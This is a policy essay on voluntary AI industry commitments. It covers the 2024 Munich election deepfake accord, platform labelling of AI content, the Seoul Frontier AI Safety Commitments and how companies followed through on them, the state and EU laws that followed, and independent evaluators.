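Indicator repeated the exercise with more than 200 images and videos in March 2026, and the platforms had improved somewhat. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media* (2026), LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube caught everything made with OpenAI's models. This suggests that the method can work when both the developer and the platform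 apply it, but people can avoid it by choosing tools that leave no mark.

### Whether deepfakes mattered in 2024

The Brennan Center acknowledges that there is no direct evidence that AI disinformation changed the outcome of a major election. Britain's Alan Turing Institute also found no significant evidence of this, according to Tech Policy Press' *The AI Election Panic*. In Romania, a possible exception, the constitutional court annulled a presidential election over Russian interference and cited the extensive use of AI, as Just Security's *The Munich Security Conference Provides an Opportunity to Improve* (2025) notes. But the decision does not show that AI, rather than the rest of the campaign, changed how people voted.

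Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that AI was ever the main problem. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they reviewed every case in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in 2024 elections. They found no intent to deceive in 39 of the 78. For example, a Californian candidate with laryngitis openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. For the other 39, they estimated that making similar content without AI would have cost at most a few hundred dollars. They also cite a count of misinformation about the US election in which crude fakes made without AI were seven times as common as AI content.

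One explanation is that false stories mostly reach people who already want to believe them, so making the stories cheaper to produce changes little. The Biden robocall partly fits this explanation, because a voice impersonator could have recorded it. The Federal Communications Commission fined the man responsible $6 million under rules that did not depend on AI or on any pledge.

This makes it hard to credit the accord with a quiet year. Microsoft's director of corporate civil responsibility had told CyberScoop in 2024 that people could judge the companies by looking back after the election. But the election would have looked much the same whether the companies had stopped the deepfakes or few people had made effective ones. Kapoor and Narayanan's evidence favours the second explanation, though they could study only fakes that somebody had found. Figures on what each company had blocked or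 removed would help settle the question, and the Brennan Center had asked companies to report them every month.

The Brennan Center replies that election results are the wrong measure, because AI is already eroding trust in information and 2024 was probably only the beginning. Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this. They worry that politicians can now dismiss genuine recordings as fakes. The prediction that deepfakes will become more effective is harder to assess, and they point out that similar forecasts before the 2020 election did not come true.

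### After the accord expired

The signatories do not appear to have renewed the accord. In February 2025, Just Security urged them to replace it with a permanent arrangement that included stable staffing, proper testing and published figures on how they enforce their policies. In Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026), an open letter of 17 June, 24 organisations asked companies to "commit, or re-commit" to the eight steps for future elections and complained that several platforms had cut back their election programmes over the previous 18 months.

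American states had meanwhile passed laws on AI election misinformation. R Street Institute's *Voters Should Prepare for AI Deepfakes Targeting Election Process* counts 20 states with such rules, 15 of which acted in 2024. Most require a label, while California, Minnesota and Texas ban some deceptive content outright. These laws are vulnerable in court because the First Amendment strongly protects false political speech (Stewart and Littau, 2026, *The Right to Lie with AI?*). *Deepfake Laws Fracture as AI Giants Pledge Self-Regulation* (Mills, 2026) reports that federal courts had struck down deepfake laws in Montana, California and Hawaii by September 2026.

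However, the First Amendment restrains only governments, so a platform may remove a fake video that a state could not ban. Voluntary action therefore matters more here than it does for software flaws, which European law now obliges companies to report. The European Union has also gone further on AI content, with transparency duties under its AI Act that began to apply in August 2026. These duties cover whether content is AI-generated, so officials do not have to decide whether a political statement is false.

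The US midterms of November 2026 were the first since the accord expired. In September, *The Second AI Election* (Norden and Harris, 2026) reported that users could easily get around the election safeguards of six popular AI models. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes Brennan Center tests from February to August, with a follow-up in October. Chatbots consistently pushed back against election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even when they had made it themselves. Senior Democrats in Congress warned companies in October about "backsliding" on election security, according to *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

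Some of the clearest problems in 2026 involved text. Ahmed recounts how Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized news outlets before OpenAI stopped them. Chatbots also gave users wrong answers. As early as February 2025, Just Security cited research in which leading chatbots gave incorrect information more than a third of the time when asked about elections. In a June 2026 open letter, Verified Voting and other groups asked developers to stop chatbots from answering questions about when, where and how to vote, and to direct users to official election websites or trusted nonpartisan sources instead. A renewed accord would not have covered such answers unless the companies had widened their definition to include text.

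## The Frontier AI Safety Commitments compared with the two accords

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments (the Seoul commitments) on 21 May 2024, three months after the Munich accord. Sixteen companies signed at first. Nine were American: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, IBM and Inflection AI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Samsung Electronics and Naver from South Korea, Zhipu from China, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, MLex (2025) reported, just before the companies' main promise was due. Microsoft and Meta (called Facebook in 2018) signed all three pledges.

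### What the companies promised in Seoul

The commitments apply to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that are at least as capable as the most advanced ones. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) has the full text, which groups eight undertakings under three outcomes.

The first outcome is that companies identify and manage risks. They promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also promise to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, and to explain how they will keep risks below those thresholds and what they will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds.

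The second outcome is accountability, which mostly means assigning staff and resources to the task. The third is transparency. Companies promise to publish how they are carrying out the commitments, except when this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets to a degree that outweighs the public benefit. They also promise to explain how, "if at all", outsiders help to assess risks and check compliance.

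To show that it was meeting these commitments, each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests its models for and what it will do if those risks appear.

As written, the promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model is stronger than anything in the two accords. But each company chooses its own thresholds, measures its own models and judges whether its safeguards are good enough. It can also revise its approach to any of the eight undertakings if it publicly explains why. The promise about dangerous models is part of the fourth undertaking, so a company could arguably weaken it and still comply with the text.

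### The comparison nobody has made

The Munich Security Conference convened the Munich accord, and its *MSC Welcomes the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments"* (2024) called the Seoul commitments "a welcome complement to the pledges made in the AI Elections Accord". No published argument appears to use either accord as a warning about the Seoul commitments.

The Brennan Center (2025) came closest to a comparison when it asked companies about the Munich accord and a 2023 White House pledge in the same email. Researchers looking for precedents have turned to older industries. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) argues that industry groups were key to improving safety in aviation and nuclear power. The comparison with the two accords must therefore rely on the documents themselves.

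| | 2018 accord | Munich accord | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convener | Companies led by Microsoft | Munich Security Conference | UK and South Korean governments |
| Signatories | 34, then 150 by 2026 | 20, then 27 | 16, then 20 |
| Dated deliverable | None in the text; a 2019 deadline for vulnerability disclosure policies came later | None | Safety framework by February 2025 |
| Duration | Open-ended | Through 2024 | Open-ended |
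| Reporting | Yearly group report without company results | "Transparency", with no schedule or format | Framework and public updates, with exceptions |
| Verification | None | None | None required |
| Penalty | None | None | None |
| Later law | EU Cyber Resilience Act | US state deepfake laws; EU AI Act labelling duties | Laws in California, New York and Illinois; EU AI Act duties for general-purpose models |

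### Who published a framework

The deadline seems to have prompted several companies to produce safety frameworks. In *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, Wildeford wrote from the Paris summit that Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and G42 had just produced frameworks and Google DeepMind had updated its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced a framework, more than half of them in 2025.

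On 19 February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, released its grades for the original 16 signatories, as announced in *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (Journal of Cyber Policy, 2025). Ten companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise, and six received an F. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-. The group called every company's risk thresholds vague. The grades are one organisation's judgement, but anyone can check whether a framework exists.

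METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, tracks which companies have published them. The December 2025 edition of its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 12 frameworks, all from Seoul signatories. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) also counts eight of the 20 signatories as having failed to honour the commitment, including all three Chinese companies.

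Some companies published frameworks that left out parts of what they had promised. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the 12 frameworks and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. The frameworks from Naver, Cohere and Nvidia had no capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which a model would need stronger safeguards.

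*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the same number of frameworks against a stricter standard. A company that adopted every competitor's best practices would have scored 54%, three times the median. The evaluation also found the commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them.

### Late, missing and weaker promises

xAI brought a draft to Paris and set itself a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. It missed that date, according to Çelebi (2025), in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now*, and does not appear to have explained the delay publicly. By December its framework was on METR's list.

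Google's case is harder to judge, because the signatories had promised to report on their models' capabilities and limits but had not said how soon after a release. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a safety report on it until April, saying that the first release was experimental. In August, Time reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. Google replied that it was honouring them and that outside testers had examined the model.

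Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of it, five of them since February 2026. That month, Time reported that version 3.0 dropped a central promise not to train a model unless Anthropic could guarantee in advance that its safeguards were adequate. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told the magazine that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors carried on. In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* urged Anthropic to reverse course on version 3.0.

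Anthropic followed the Seoul procedure for revisions by giving its reasons openly, but that is little comfort. A promise to hold back a dangerous model has to withstand competition, and a company with one of the most developed frameworks had concluded that it could not withstand that pressure alone.

Mistral had still published no framework when METR made its list. It also received an F in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index and responded that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Its response did not address the Seoul promise.

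### An earlier pledge to the White House

Half of the 20 Seoul signatories had already made a voluntary pledge to the White House in 2023. They repeated much of it in Seoul as "current best practices", including promises on watermarks, cybersecurity and rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Their record on that pledge is therefore more direct evidence about the Seoul commitments than the record of either accord.

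*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. It divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had an external team attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6% of them, and the whole team settled the rest. A company earned a point only if its own published material, collected by the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

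The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first with 83.3% and Apple last with 13.3%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, compared with 44.6% for the eight that joined two months later. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already matched the pledge more closely. If so, signing had little effect on some of the high scores.

Companies did best on watermarks and other provenance signals, averaging 92.2%. Many earned full marks because they made no audio or image models and so had nothing to label. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%. Even that figure overstates the benefit to users, since later tests of social platforms found that most labels never reached them.

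Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and could be copied by a thief. The average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. The study's results section gives an average of 22.9%, but its company-level scores are consistent with 17%. A company that scored zero may have kept its precautions secret, which can be sensible. But at least one company had published something on each of the three indicators in this area, so others could probably have disclosed more.

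Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish what they have done for each commitment, for instance six months after signing. A Seoul framework meets only part of that request because it sets out what a company plans to do, so outsiders need a second document to learn whether the company did it.

### How far the analogy holds

The strongest similarity is that the companies judge their own success. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that under such pledges "labs define what safety means", test themselves against their own standards and interpret the results. The Seoul companies can keep their firmest promise by setting a high threshold, just as a platform could keep its Munich promise by detecting very little.

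The rates of follow-through are also similar. By December 2025, 12 of 20 Seoul signatories had a safety framework. Two-thirds of the 2018 accord's members had a vulnerability disclosure policy in 2021, after the deadline the group had set itself. A safety framework is much harder to write than a disclosure policy, but in both cases the companies had agreed to publish a document by a fixed date, a large minority did not, and no formal penalty followed.

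Success would be at least as hard to recognise for the Seoul frameworks as it was for the Munich accord. They address events rarer than election deepfakes, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, so a few years without one would be almost no evidence of whether the frameworks work.

The main difference is that the Seoul signatories committed to publishing a document. The Midas Project published grades nine days after the deadline, whereas the Brennan Center had to write to the Munich signatories and accept their answers unchecked. Unlike the two accords, the Seoul commitments let readers compare companies' thresholds and see when a company lowers them, as Anthropic did.

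The number of signatories also matters. Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, covered well over a hundred firms that the public could hardly tell apart. With only 20 companies and regularly published grades, a careless developer is less able to benefit from the industry's reputation. It is unclear whether companies lose customers or staff because of a bad grade.

The governments' role as conveners seems to have mattered less. They provided a deadline and a public venue, but the companies did not task them with checking compliance. Computer Weekly asked the British technology department when it would push for mandatory commitments, and the department answered that the agreements "speak for themselves" (*AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*, 2024). Politico had reported a month earlier that three of four leading developers had yet to give Britain's testers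 the early access to models promised at the previous summit.

The two accords therefore give good reason to doubt that a company will keep a vague or burdensome promise that nobody enforces. They are weaker evidence of how outsiders can use a published framework, or of what happens once legislators take an interest in it.

### Do pledges delay law or prepare it?

When the White House pledge appeared in 2023, GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* said it was too early to know whether it would be "a building block for or a blocker to regulation". People had asked the same about the 2018 accord. In *Microsoft's Tech Accord*, Kaspar suggested it might be an attempt to show that companies could behave responsibly without new legal duties.

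The more hopeful view is that pledges can serve as a trial run for formal rules. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) argued that self-regulation would probably not be enough on its own but could build the infrastructure those rules need. Wildeford adds that airlines followed voluntary standards before regulators adopted them, and that courts may use common industry practice to decide whether a company was negligent. He also warns that companies can take credit for a pledge and later abandon it, and that AI may advance too quickly for voluntary practices to become law in time.

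State legislation since 2025 mostly fits the trial-run account. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, according to METR's excerpt from the law. This makes the framework that companies promised in Seoul a legal duty. The law also requires companies to report safety incidents within 15 days and protects whistleblowers.

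New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers, a trade publication, it will require developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and will require audits, which all three voluntary pledges lacked. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, from 2028.

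The Seoul commitments had less influence on the EU AI Act, because EU ministers gave it final approval on the same day the companies made them. The later code of practice, which explains how developers can comply with the Act, more closely resembles the frameworks. Developers who follow it set measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported.

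These laws have already changed what companies publish. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI produced fuller frameworks as the legal deadlines approached, but that these had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clear rules about who decides. Requiring companies to comply with their own frameworks may make this worse, because vague promises carry less legal risk than precise ones.

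The US government has so far relied on pledges instead of law. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball reported on 30 September 2026 that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI had signed a four-point plan on independent audits and internal controls, and concluded that the United States would stick to self-regulation for major developers. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, a commentary from the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomed the plan as a path towards a self-regulatory standard but thought it left questions open.

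Britain was also still collecting pledges from AI developers. LaCasse reported on 4 December 2026, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the signatories of ten new principles drafted by the nonprofit Ditchley Foundation.

The Seoul commitments did not prevent legislation where legislators wanted it, and they gave those legislators a working model. It is harder to show that pledges delayed a federal law. An administration that prefers self-regulation might not have pursued one even without them, though new pledges make that choice easier to defend.

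### Checks from inside and from regulators

Two developers have recently gone further than they promised in Seoul. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI described its agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays.

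Such evaluators can check things that readers of a framework must take on trust, such as whether staff ran the promised tests and whether managers heeded the results. At OpenAI, they can check only subjects within the agreed scope. They cannot order either company to change a threshold or withhold a model, and they have no access to the other 18 signatories. METR also has some stake in the outcome because it invented the kind of document it may now be checking.

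The Brennan Center had proposed a more independent arrangement for any future election accord. Signatories would pay into a common fund for audits, and a board of outside experts would supervise the auditors. A company would then have less influence over who examined it and which questions they asked.

The US Federal Trade Commission can investigate companies without their consent. In mid-October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the commission wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios later reported that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. Anthropic said the inquiry could be costly and force changes to how it designs its models.

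The commission is using its existing power over unfair or deceptive practices and has not publicly tied the inquiry to the Seoul commitments. Still, an investigator can compare a precise statement in a published framework with the company's internal records.
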